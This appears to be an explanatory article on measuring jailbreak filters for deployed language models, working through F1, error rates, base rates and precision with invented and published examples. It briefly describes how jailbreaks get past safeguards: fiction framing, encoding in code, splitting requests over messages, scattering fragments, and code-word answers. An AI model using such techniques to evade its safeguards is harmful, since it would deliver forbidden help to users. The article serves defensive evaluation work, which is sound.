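# Evaluating jailbreak defences for deployed language models: what F1, true positive rate and false positive rate hide

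## What a jailbreak filter does and how its errors are counted

Developers use safety training to teach large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions to make a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, written to make a model give help that its safety rules forbid. Its author may present the request as fiction, put it into code, or spread it over several messages that each look harmless. Safety training stops only some of these attempts, so developers also run a filter, which is a classifier beside the model that scores prompts, answers or both, and blocks those that score above a threshold. Researchers also call this filter a guardrail, a guard model, a safeguard or a detector.

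A filter can greatly increase the share of jailbreak attempts refused, depending on the model and the attacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a Claude model on jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons that they had kept out of the filters' training data. The model alone refused 14% of the attempts, and adding filters on its prompts and answers raised this to more than 95%.

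Filters also block some harmless requests, because these can resemble forbidden ones. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most strictly controlled chemicals. The two kinds of request share much of their vocabulary. An attack prompt is one that the filter should block, and a benign prompt is one that it should let through. When the filter blocks a benign prompt, the user gets a wrongful refusal.

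### Where the filter sits

A filter on the prompt can run before the model has written anything. A blocked prompt then uses no computation in the large model, but the filter has to predict from the request alone what the answer would contain. A filter on the answer examines the text that could do the harm, but users of a chat assistant see the answer appear word by word, so blocking it at the end is too late. The answer filter that Sharma and colleagues built therefore produces a new score after every token (a word or a piece of a word). Each score predicts whether the whole answer will turn out harmful, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. A slow prompt filter can also keep users waiting for the answer. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the model start writing while the filter examines the prompt, and holds the text back until the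 filter has decided, so the user waits only for the slower of the two.

Some filters examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, rather than the text of the prompt or the answer. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak filters (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), lists these as a separate stage between prompt and answer.

Attackers have got past filters that check the prompt and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter fragments of a request through a long, harmless-looking text, and others that get the model to answer in code words whose meaning only the prompt reveals. To counter them, the paper introduces an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that led to it. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older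 pair of filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is less than half the rate, but the counts are small. At the older rate, testers would have found about four in 226,000 queries, and the difference between four and two could easily be chance. Attackers also needed longer against the exchange classifier. Four jailbreaks that worked on every target question against the older system took an average of 27 hours each, while the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The new filter cost about 50% more to run.

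Developers often combine several filters, and how they combine them affects both kinds of error. If any one filter can block a prompt, adding another can only increase the number of attack and benign prompts blocked. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. In one of its tests, the prompt filter alone caught 93.1% of attacks, and the prompt and answer filters together caught 93.9%. Cunningham and colleagues later turned to a cascade, in which a first filter that needs little computation sends about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second filter, and only the second can refuse. A false alarm in the first stage then uses some extra computation without the user noticing, but an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

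### From a score to a decision

A filter of this kind gives each prompt or answer a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious text, and blocks anything that scores above the threshold. Suppose a filter gives three attack prompts the scores 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and three benign prompts the scores 0.55, 0.20 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.6, it blocks two of the attack prompts and none of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 blocks the third attack prompt too, but also the benign prompt that scored 0.55. No threshold gets all six right, because one benign prompt scores higher than one attack prompt.

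Setting a filter's threshold means choosing which errors to accept. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for their first comparison so that each system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. A team could equally choose the share of attacks it wants to catch and accept the resulting refusal rate.

### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

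To count a filter's errors, researchers run it at a fixed threshold on a test set of prompts that they have already labelled as attack or benign. Take a set of 1,000 attack prompts and 1,000 benign prompts, and two invented filters. Filter A blocks 99% of the attack prompts and 5% of the benign ones. Filter B blocks 85% of the attack prompts and 0.1% of the benign ones. Every prompt lands in one of four cells:

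| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000 attack prompts** | True positives (TP): A 990, B 850 | False negatives (FN): A 10, B 150 |
| **1,000 benign prompts** | False positives (FP): A 50, B 1 | True negatives (TN): A 950, B 999 |

"Positive" here means only that the filter raised an alarm. False negatives are missed attacks, and false positives are wrongful refusals. All the usual measures except one come from these four counts:

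| Measure | Formula | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (T), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 99% | 85% |
| False positive rate (F) | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 0.1% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 990 / 1,040 = 95.2% | 850 / 851 = 99.9% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 1,980 / 2,040 = 0.971 | 1,700 / 1,851 = 0.918 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all prompts | 97% | 92.45% |
| Base rate (π) | (TP + FN) / all prompts | 50% | 50% |

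The true positive rate is the share of attack prompts that the filter blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it blocks. Each uses one row of the table of outcomes, so adding more benign prompts of the same kind to the test would not change either rate, apart from chance. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that are attack prompts. It uses both rows, so it depends on the mix of prompts in the test and falls when attacks are rare. Accuracy, the share of all prompts that the filter treats correctly, also depends on the mix. The base rate is the share of all prompts that are attack prompts, in a test set or in real traffic. Here it is 50% because the test set has equal numbers of attack and benign prompts.

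The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × T / (precision + T)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A filter with perfect precision that caught only 10% of attacks would have an ordinary average of 55% but an F1 of 18%. People use F1 because a filter needs both good precision and good recall to score well. F1 adds no information beyond precision and recall, and any two of the three numbers determine the third. For example, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its filter, ARBITER, had a recall of 96.15% and an F1 of 97.64% on a set of jailbreak prompts, which implies a precision of about 99.2%. The F1 formula gives equal weight to missed attacks and wrongful refusals and leaves out the count of true negatives.

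AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the one measure that cannot be calculated from the four counts. The curve plots T against F as the threshold moves through every possible value. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. The six prompts above make nine pairs of one attack and one benign prompt. The attack prompt scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds perfectly. Since AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, it measures how well a classifier ranks prompts, but not how many it blocks at a particular threshold. Filters A and B could be the same classifier at two thresholds, and they would then have the same AUROC.

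On the balanced set, filter A has the higher F1 (0.971 to 0.918) and the higher accuracy. It makes 60 mistakes to filter B's 151, and neither measure distinguishes A's 50 wrongful refusals from 50 missed attacks. A reader of a results table would pick A, but these scores don't show whether A is the better filter to deploy in an assistant where attacks are rare, attackers can try again, and each wrongful refusal leaves a user without help.

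### What recent papers report

Real filters present the same choice. Chang and colleagues compared GuardrailAgent, in which language-model agents check each prompt and answer against a growing store of known jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta. They used over 1,400 attack prompts, and benign prompts that a chatbot had written. When the filters protected ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of attacks and had an F1 score of 0.958, while Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0% and had an F1 score of 0.835. But Llama Guard 4 had the lower false positive rate on a revised version of the benign set, 0.1% compared with 1.6% for GuardrailAgent. The paper's abstract gives the detection rate and the F1 score but neither false positive rate.

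F1 is a common headline figure. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for Chinese-language text, names it as the core metric. But the label covers several calculations. Chang and colleagues calculate one score with attack prompts as the class to find and another with benign prompts as that class, then average the two, weighted by the number of prompts in each class. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) uses both the plain F1 for harmful prompts and an unweighted average over the two classes, which were 0.852 and 0.866 on one test set. For filter B, switching from the plain score to the average would raise the figure from 0.918 to 0.924. That would not help B against A, but the gap between rival filters is sometimes no larger. Some papers also report AUROC alongside F1. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports AUROC values above 0.98 for classifiers that guard diffusion language models, which write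 a passage by repeatedly refining all of it.

Other papers report the two kinds of error separately. *DARWIN* (2026) reports T as "unsafe recall" and 1 − F as "benign pass rate". Many more report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that end in a harmful answer, which *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes as the field's main metric for the effectiveness of attacks. This rate can be lower than 1 − T, because the model itself may refuse a prompt that the filter has missed. If the model behind filter B refused 100 of the 150 attack prompts that got past, the attack success rate would be 5%, although the filter had missed 15%. Because a low attack success rate can be due largely to the model, Wang and colleagues also report the share of attacks that pass the filter, whatever the model then does with them.

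Evaluations should report a false positive rate alongside the attack success rate, because a filter that blocked every request would reduce attack success to zero. Yin and colleagues report both in their abstract. Their defence cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 29.3% to 10.0%, with false positive rates of 2.2% and 1.6% on two sets of benign requests. Papers vary in how well they measure false positives. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested three defences on 10 benign prompts, so the smallest nonzero false positive rate they could have measured was 10%. They did not measure refusals of benign prompts for the defence they found most effective, a safety reminder in the model's instructions.

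Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers lead with the production refusal rate, which is measured on live traffic rather than a test set. It is the share of all real requests that the filter blocks, rightly or wrongly. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters raised refusals on Claude's traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues reported a rate of 0.05% for their final system.

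## Why most blocked prompts can be harmless when attacks are rare

Precision, the share of blocked requests that are attacks, can be much lower on live traffic than on a test set. On the balanced test set, 95.2% of filter A's blocks and 99.9% of filter B's were correct. In an assistant where one request in a thousand is an attack, those figures fall to 1.9% and 46%, although each filter's true and false positive rates are unchanged. Developers can't see this drop in the production refusal rate, because it counts all blocked requests, harmless or not.

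### From error rates to precision

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives precision, the share of blocked prompts that are attacks, from T, F and the base rate π. Pick a request at random. With probability π it is an attack, and the filter then blocks it with probability T, so the chance of a blocked attack is πT. With probability 1 − π it is benign, and the filter then blocks it with probability F, so the chance of a wrongful refusal is (1 − π)F. Every blocked request is one or the other, so

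precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

In a balanced test set π and 1 − π are equal and cancel out, which leaves T / (T + F).

Suppose an assistant receives 10 million requests a day. At a base rate of 0.1%, 10,000 of them are attack prompts and 9,990,000 are benign. At 0.01%, 1,000 are attack prompts and 9,999,000 are benign.

| Base rate | Filter | Attack prompts blocked | Benign prompts blocked | Precision |
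|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | A | 9,900 | 499,500 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | B | 8,500 | 9,990 | 46% |
| 0.01% | A | 990 | 499,950 | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | B | 850 | 9,999 | 7.8% |

The number of wrongful refusals hardly changes between the two base rates, because nearly all requests are benign in both cases. Precision falls because there are fewer attacks to catch. At a base rate of 0.1%, filter A blocks 1,400 more attack prompts a day than filter B, but it also blocks 489,510 more benign ones, or about 350 extra wrongful refusals for each extra attack blocked. At 0.01%, the ratio is about 3,500 to one.

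Dividing πT by (1 − π)F gives the number of correct blocks for each wrongful one:

correct blocks per wrongful block = π / (1 − π) × T / F

Only T / F depends on the filter. It is 19.8 for filter A and 850 for filter B, so B has the higher precision at every base rate, as long as T and F stay the same. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that detect false references in scientific papers, draws the same conclusion. At a base rate of 2%, the language model GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 references it flagged were genuine. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the false references, more than GPT-5.1 did, but their precision was below 3% because they also flagged more of the genuine ones.

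For half of all blocks to be correct, πT must equal (1 − π)F, which gives

F = πT / (1 − π)

When attacks are rare, a filter's false positive rate must be slightly below the base rate of attacks for at least half of the prompts it blocks to be attacks. At a base rate of 0.1%, filter A would need a false positive rate of 0.099%, about a fiftieth of its actual 5%. Filter B would need 0.085%, and its actual rate is 0.1%. At a base rate of 0.01%, both limits would be ten times lower.

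A filter that does well on a test set can still block mostly harmless prompts when attacks are rare. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports a filter with a true positive rate of 99.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Jailbreaks make up 17% of the paper's collection (3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts), and at that mix 99.5% of blocked prompts would be jailbreaks. With the same error rates, that share would fall to 50% if jailbreaks were 0.1% of prompts, and to 9% if they were 0.01%.

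Research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, faces the same problem. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how many attacks each filter catches at a false positive rate of 1%, because a deployed filter sees far more benign text than injected text. Even at that rate, if 0.1% of texts contained attacks, only 9% of the texts blocked by a filter that caught every attack would contain one. *PromptShield* (2025) rejects a false positive rate of 3% as one no provider would welcome, and 3% of 10 million daily requests is 300,000.

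Some test sets contain mostly attacks. In the combined set of *From Detection to Decision* (2026), 88.2% of the examples are attacks, so a filter that blocked everything would have a precision of 88.2%. The paper attributes its high scores on precision-based metrics partly to this mix.

### Axelsson and the base-rate fallacy

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a positive test. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among 10,000 people, the test will usually find the one who is sick, but it will also give about 100 healthy people a positive result, so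 someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

He then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is then 20 in a million, or 0.002%. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alarms would drop to 58%, so the detection rate matters much less than the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer would receive about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

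Axelsson expected the officer to start ignoring the alarms, but he had no experiments from computer security to support this. In the longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he drew on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. He inferred from these that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also assumed his base rate, and in the 1999 paper he called his probabilities subjective and asked for measurements to replace them.

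The same arithmetic applies to jailbreak filters, but the consequences differ. An intrusion alarm goes to a person, who can dismiss it. A jailbreak filter usually refuses without human review, so a false alarm leaves the user without an answer. Precision matters to the provider once staff act on the blocks, for instance by reading the blocked conversations or suspending accounts. If staff read every prompt that filter A blocked at a base rate of 0.1%, they would read about 51 prompts for each attack they found. Low precision matters less in the first filter of a cascade, because that filter can't refuse anything.

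Axelsson also looked at events that raise no alarm. When attacks are rare, nearly all such events are harmless, almost regardless of how good the detector is. At a base rate of 0.1%, 99.999% of the prompts that filter A lets through are benign, as are 99.985% of those that filter B lets through. With no filter at all, 99.9% of prompts would be benign. A high percentage of benign prompts among those a provider's filter lets through therefore mostly reflects how rare attacks are.

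Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with a rare exception at 1 in 1,000. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% of them. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 77% of those who answered said the fallacy occurs frequently in the field. Only 36% of the authors they contacted replied, so the survey is weak evidence. The 10% and 77% figures needn't conflict, because the reviewers judged what the papers said and gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

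### How common attack prompts are in real traffic

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee an AI agent's misconduct, uses a base rate of "roughly 8%" for malicious queries to deployed models. It calculates that a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% would then have a precision of 44%. The paper takes the 8% from two public chat logs, ToxicChat and WildChat. Both contain about that share of toxic prompts, which are not the same as jailbreaks.

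*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counted toxic messages and jailbreaks separately in a sample of the opening messages that people sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. An automatic classifier set aside many messages that were almost certainly harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest. Of 10,166 messages, 7.10% were toxic, and 1.75% were jailbreaks, in which the user tried to trick the chatbot into producing toxic text. At a base rate of 1.75%, the detector in the *PreAct-Bench* example would have a precision of 14%.

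Neither ToxicChat label exactly matches what a filter should block. A crude insult can be toxic without asking for anything forbidden, and a plain request for forbidden help isn't a jailbreak because it involves no trick. *CourtGuard* (2026) found that the two labels don't convert cleanly into a single safe-or-unsafe verdict, especially where the chatbot had refused a jailbreak.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is larger and covers a longer period. The researchers offered free access to ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. They ran two automatic classifiers on about 2.6 million user messages. Detoxify, an open classifier, flagged 8.12% as toxic, and OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 6.05%. At least one of them flagged 10.46%, and both flagged 3.73%. When the researchers checked messages that only one classifier had flagged,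 most were toxic, so 3.73% probably understates the share of toxic messages.

Sexual content made up 88.51% of the messages that Moderation flagged. Without it, the flagged share falls from 6.05% to about 0.7%. A provider that allows sexual writing but forbids help with weapons would therefore face a base rate much lower than 6.05%.

Zhao and colleagues also counted copies of seven well-known jailbreak prompts that had circulated online. They found 9,845, or about 0.37% of user messages if each copy was a separate message. The count excludes jailbreaks that users wrote themselves and less popular ones they copied, so it is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all jailbreaks.

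*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a log of a million conversations with 25 models, uses "attempt" more loosely. It counts a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if Moderation flagged any user message in it, even if the user made no effort to trick the model. It also reports that the tool missed many potentially harmful conversations. When Zhao and colleagues ran Moderation on 1,000 examples sampled from this log, it flagged 3.08% of user messages.

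The most recent of these collections, *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), extends to October 2025. It contains 142,808 conversations that people had shared through public links from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Moderation flagged 2.9% of user messages.

| Log | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | March–April 2023 | Toxic, by human label | 7.10% |
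| ToxicChat | March–April 2023 | Jailbreak, by human label | 1.75% |
| WildChat | April 2023–May 2024 | Toxic, by either classifier | 10.46% |
| WildChat | April 2023–May 2024 | Copies of seven known jailbreaks | about 0.37% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | published 2023 | Flagged by Moderation, small sample | 3.08% |
| ShareChat | April 2023–October 2025 | Flagged by Moderation | 2.9% |

Differences in definition explain much of the spread, and how each team collected its conversations probably explains some of the rest. WildChat didn't require an account, which may have attracted people who didn't want certain requests linked to their own accounts. ShareChat contains only conversations that people were willing to publish, and they may have left out embarrassing ones.

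The classifiers add errors of their own. On ToxicChat's human-labelled test set, Moderation caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages and 10.5% of the jailbreaks, with a precision of 84.3%. If it had performed equally badly on WildChat, the 6.05% of user messages it flagged there would imply that more than 40% were toxic. That isn't believable, so the tool's true positive rate must differ a great deal between logs, and nobody can use the ToxicChat rate to correct the other figures.

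None of these logs is a random sample of a large assistant's private traffic. Piet and colleagues point out that testing on that traffic would be most accurate, but privacy restrictions keep outside researchers from accessing it.

### Estimating the base rate from refusals

A provider can try to work out π from its own refusal rate. The production refusal rate, q, is the denominator of the precision formula:

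q = πT + (1 − π)F

Solving for π gives

π = (q − F) / (T − F)

Filter B blocks 18,490 of the 10 million requests when the base rate is 0.1%, so q is 0.1849%. Subtracting F leaves 0.0849%, and dividing that by T − F, which is 84.9%, recovers the base rate of 0.1%.

The formula also works for filter A if its error rates are known exactly. Here q is 5.094% and F is 5%, so the estimate depends on a difference of only 0.094 percentage points. If the developer believes A's false positive rate is 5% but it is really 5.1% on live traffic, the estimate is 0.21%, about twice the true base rate. If the real rate is 4.9%, the estimate is slightly below zero. Small errors in the false positive rate also distort filter B's estimate when attacks are rarer. At a base rate of 0.01%, mistaking a false positive rate of 0.12% for 0.1% more than triples the estimate.

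Errors of this size are hard to avoid. If a filter's false positive rate is 5%, an estimate from 1,000 benign prompts will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points through chance alone, which is seven times the base rate that the developer wants to find. A larger test reduces the chance error, but it doesn't correct for differences between the test prompts and what users send. A rise in q also doesn't necessarily mean that attacks have increased, because a new school term could bring more chemistry homework questions that the filter mistakes for forbidden requests.

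Labelling a sample of blocked prompts works better, because it measures precision directly and F drops out:

π = q × precision / T

For filter A, 1,000 blocked prompts would include about 19 attacks, which would give an estimated base rate of 0.1% with a typical error of about 0.02 percentage points. To get an error that small by measuring F, the developer would need about a million benign test prompts, all representative of live traffic. The estimate still depends on T, and the evidence about T is in the prompts that the filter let through. If the developer assumed that filter A caught 99% of attacks when it caught only half, the estimated base rate would be about half the true value.

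Blocked attacks can't outnumber all blocks, so π can be at most q / T. Anthropic's final Constitutional Classifiers system had a refusal rate of 0.05%. If it caught at least half of the attacks in its traffic, attacks made up at most 0.1% of requests. If it caught 85%, the limit is about 0.06%. These limits apply only to the kinds of request the system was meant to stop, such as help with chemical weapons, so they are compatible with the much higher figures from the chat logs, which mostly count sexual or offensive text. For a filter with such a narrow target, 0.1% and 0.01% are reasonable base rates to use in calculations.

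### When the base rate changes

The data support the objection that no product has a single base rate. In ShareChat, Moderation flagged 1.3% of user messages on Perplexity and 4.0% on Grok. A few people can also account for many attacks. In WildChat, 211 users sent one of the seven known jailbreak prompts 3,903 times. Arp and colleagues warn that changes in attackers' behaviour can alter the ratio of attacks to benign cases over time, and that a detector that can't adapt will get worse.

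So a precision calculated at one base rate shouldn't pass for a fixed property of the filter. A developer can instead ask how common attacks would have to be before most blocks were correct. Rearranging the condition for a precision of one half gives

π = F / (T + F)

Most of the prompts filter A blocks would be harmless at any base rate below 4.8%, including ToxicChat's jailbreak rate of 1.75%. For filter B, the threshold is 0.12%. If filter A's task were instead to stop all toxic text, and 10.46% of prompts were toxic, as in WildChat, about 70% of its blocks would be correct. Whether most blocked prompts are harmless therefore depends partly on what the filter is meant to stop.

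Overall precision can also hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose that half of the 10 million daily requests come from a tutoring product that nobody attacks, and that all 10,000 attack prompts come from elsewhere. Filter B's overall precision is still 46%, but all 5,000 of the tutoring requests it blocks are harmless, while 63% of the other requests it blocks are attacks.

Attackers can raise the base rate by sending more prompts. If someone with a script adds 100,000 attack prompts in a day, the base rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Filter B's precision then rises from 46% to 90% and filter A's from 1.9% to 18%, if both catch the new attacks as often as the old ones. Filter B still refuses 9,990 benign requests, and it now misses 16,500 attack prompts instead of 1,500.

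## How the F1 score changes with the share of attacks

On a balanced test set, filter A has the higher F1 score, 0.971 to filter B's 0.918. If only one prompt in a thousand is an attack, A's score falls to 0.038 and B's to 0.597, although their true and false positive rates don't change. F1 falls because precision falls when attacks are rarer. An F1 score therefore applies to a particular mix of prompts and can mislead anyone who deploys the filter on a different one.

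### F1 at any base rate

For each prompt it receives, a filter produces on average πT true positives, (1 − π)F false positives and π(1 − T) false negatives. Putting these into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and collecting terms gives

F1 = 2πT / (π(1 + T) + (1 − π)F)

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula. For the two invented filters, the results are:

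| Base rate | Benign prompts per attack | F1 of filter A | F1 of filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.971 | 0.918 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.811 | 0.914 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.285 | 0.872 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.038 | 0.597 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.004 | 0.143 |

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by π makes the pattern easier to see. With r for the number of benign prompts per attack, (1 − π)/π,

F1 = 2T / (1 + T + rF)

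False positives affect the F1 score only through rF, the number of wrongful refusals per attack prompt. For filter A, rF is 0.05 on the balanced set and about 50 when 0.1% of prompts are attacks. For filter B, it rises from 0.001 to about 1.

The two filters have the same F1 when

r = (T_A − T_B) / (T_B × F_A − T_A × F_B) = 0.14 / 0.04151 = 3.37

That is a base rate of about 23%. Filter A has the higher F1 above this rate, and filter B has the higher F1 below it. When nearly all prompts are attacks, F1 is close to 2T / (1 + T), so the filter with the higher T has the higher F1. When attacks are very rare, F1 is close to 2πT / F, so the ranking depends on T / F, as it does for precision. The ranking of two filters by F1 will therefore reverse at some base rate whenever one has the higher T and the other has the higher T / F.

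The F1 ranking of real filters can also change with the share of attacks. Chang and colleagues found that GuardrailAgent caught more attacks than Llama Guard 4 but also blocked more benign prompts. At the error rates they measured, GuardrailAgent has the higher plain F1 only when attacks make up more than about 4.6% of prompts. If attacks made up 0.1%, GuardrailAgent would score about 0.10 and Llama Guard 4 about 0.53. The second figure is rough because Llama Guard 4's false positive rate is rounded to 0.1% and could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%.

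Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, 2020) showed the same reversal with two classifiers and warned that researchers could exploit it by choosing a class mix that favours their own method. They recommend plotting F1 against the base rate instead of reporting a single score.

### Two published scores

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called SPD. It examines the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens at the start of its answer, so it needs to run the model only once. The paper compares SPD with older defences and reports an F1 score for each. It states that it puts rates in place of counts in the usual F1 formula: the true positive rate T for true positives, the false positive rate F for false positives, and 1 − T for false negatives.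 Readers can easily miss that this gives attacks and harmless prompts equal weight, as if the test set had equal numbers of each.

The test set for the model Llama 2 had 1,100 attack prompts and 2,400 benign ones. One of the older defences, SmoothLLM, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and goes by the majority of the model's responses. Based on the paper's percentages and test-set sizes, the version that swaps characters blocked 1,076 attack prompts and 2,045 benign ones. The paper gives it an F1 of 0.69, which matches a calculation from the true and false positive rates that assumes equal numbers of attack and benign prompts. Calculated from the actual counts, F1 is 2,152 / 4,221, or 0.51.

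The way F1 is calculated also affects the order of two other defences. Self-defense, in which a model judges whether an answer is harmful, has a reported F1 of 0.90, and a filter that blocks prompts made of improbable text has 0.82. Calculated from counts, the scores are 0.802 and 0.805, which puts the filter slightly ahead. At a base rate of 0.1%, they would be 0.009 and 0.045. The filter caught none of the 300 prompts from one of the two attack methods, which neither F1 calculation shows. SPD has the highest F1 under both calculations, so the paper's main claim doesn't depend on which is used.

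The second case is a commercial product. The web page for NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* gives an F1 of 0.9601, a false positive rate of 0.0042 and a false negative rate of 0.0435 on JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks and benign prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar places. These three numbers are enough to work out the mix of prompts, because solving the F1 formula for r gives

r = (2T / F1 − 1 − T) / F = 8.57

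So about 10.4% of the test prompts were attacks. At the same error rates, the formula gives an F1 of 0.81 if attacks are 1% of prompts, 0.31 if they are 0.1%, and 0.04 if they are 0.01%. NVIDIA does not report these three scores, which are calculated from the published rates.

A set of 666 jailbreaks and 5,721 benign prompts would have this mix. If the filter blocked 637 of the jailbreaks and 24 of the benign prompts, its results would match all three published figures exactly. NVIDIA's page lists a set of that size, but under a different name and as training data. NVIDIA may have put the test set's description in the wrong place or, more worryingly, the test may have reused training prompts.

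The same calculation can expose errors in published tables. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024), the paper behind NVIDIA's filter, reports results for six detectors on its own test set. The figures for five detectors imply that about 8.9% of the prompts were attacks. The figures for the sixth, gpt-3.5-turbo, imply 0.6%, which can't be right if all six received the same prompts. With 8.9% attacks, its F1 of 0.2438 would require a false positive rate of about 49%, but the table gives 3.13%. The model's false positive rates on the paper's other two test sets were 34% and 72%, so the 3.13% is probably a misprint.

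### What F1 leaves out

Because F1 leaves out true negatives, it can hide a large difference in false positive rates. Suppose a filter correctly blocks 990 of 1,000 attack prompts and wrongly blocks 50 benign prompts. Its F1 is 0.971 whether the test set held 1,000 benign prompts or 100,000, but its false positive rate is 5% in the first case and 0.05% in the second. F1 depends on the number of false positives, not the rate, although *CourtGuard* describes it as measuring the balance between correct classifications and false positive rates. A filter that blocks most benign prompts can therefore still get a high F1 if the test set contains few of them.

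The extreme case is a filter that blocks everything. Its T and F are both 1, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A filter that flags every prompt has an F1 score of 0.67 on a balanced set, 0.18 if 10% of prompts are attacks, and 0.002 if 0.1% are. It would score 0.94 on the combined test set of *From Detection to Decision*, which is mostly attacks. So an F1 score of 0.7 can be nearly worthless or very good, depending on the share of attacks.

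*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a classifier from the company Deepset that caught 99.8% of attacks but also blocked 82.4% of benign prompts, and called the latter rate unusable. On a balanced set, those rates would give an F1 of 0.71.

F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. At a base rate of 0.1%, filter A has an F1 of 0.038 for finding attacks and 0.974 for finding benign prompts. In the weighted average that Chang and colleagues use, benign prompts would make up 99.9% of the weight at this base rate. Filter A's weighted F1 would be 0.973, slightly higher than its 0.970 on the balanced set, and a filter that blocked nothing would score 0.9985. A weighted F1 from one paper and a plain F1 from another could therefore differ by almost 1 even if the filters performed equally well.

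Plain F1 has an advantage over accuracy when attacks are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a filter that blocks nothing has 99.9% accuracy, higher than filter B's 99.89% and filter A's 95.0%, but its F1 is zero. Galinkin and Sablotny say they report F1 instead of accuracy because jailbreak datasets are imbalanced. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) cites a review of 517 papers about imbalanced data, of which 201 still used accuracy.

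F1 also has an advantage over AUROC. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) explains that AUROC compares false positives with the huge number of benign cases, which makes them look few. Precision and F1 compare them with the attacks caught. At a realistic base rate, F1 puts filter B well ahead of filter A, which makes sense because each extra attack that A blocks comes with about 350 extra wrongful refusals. A contest or an automatic search over many filters also needs a single number to rank by. Much of the trouble with F1 comes from calculating it on an unrealistic mix of attacks and benign requests, and correcting for the mix can remove that part of the trouble.

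### The price F1 sets on a missed attack

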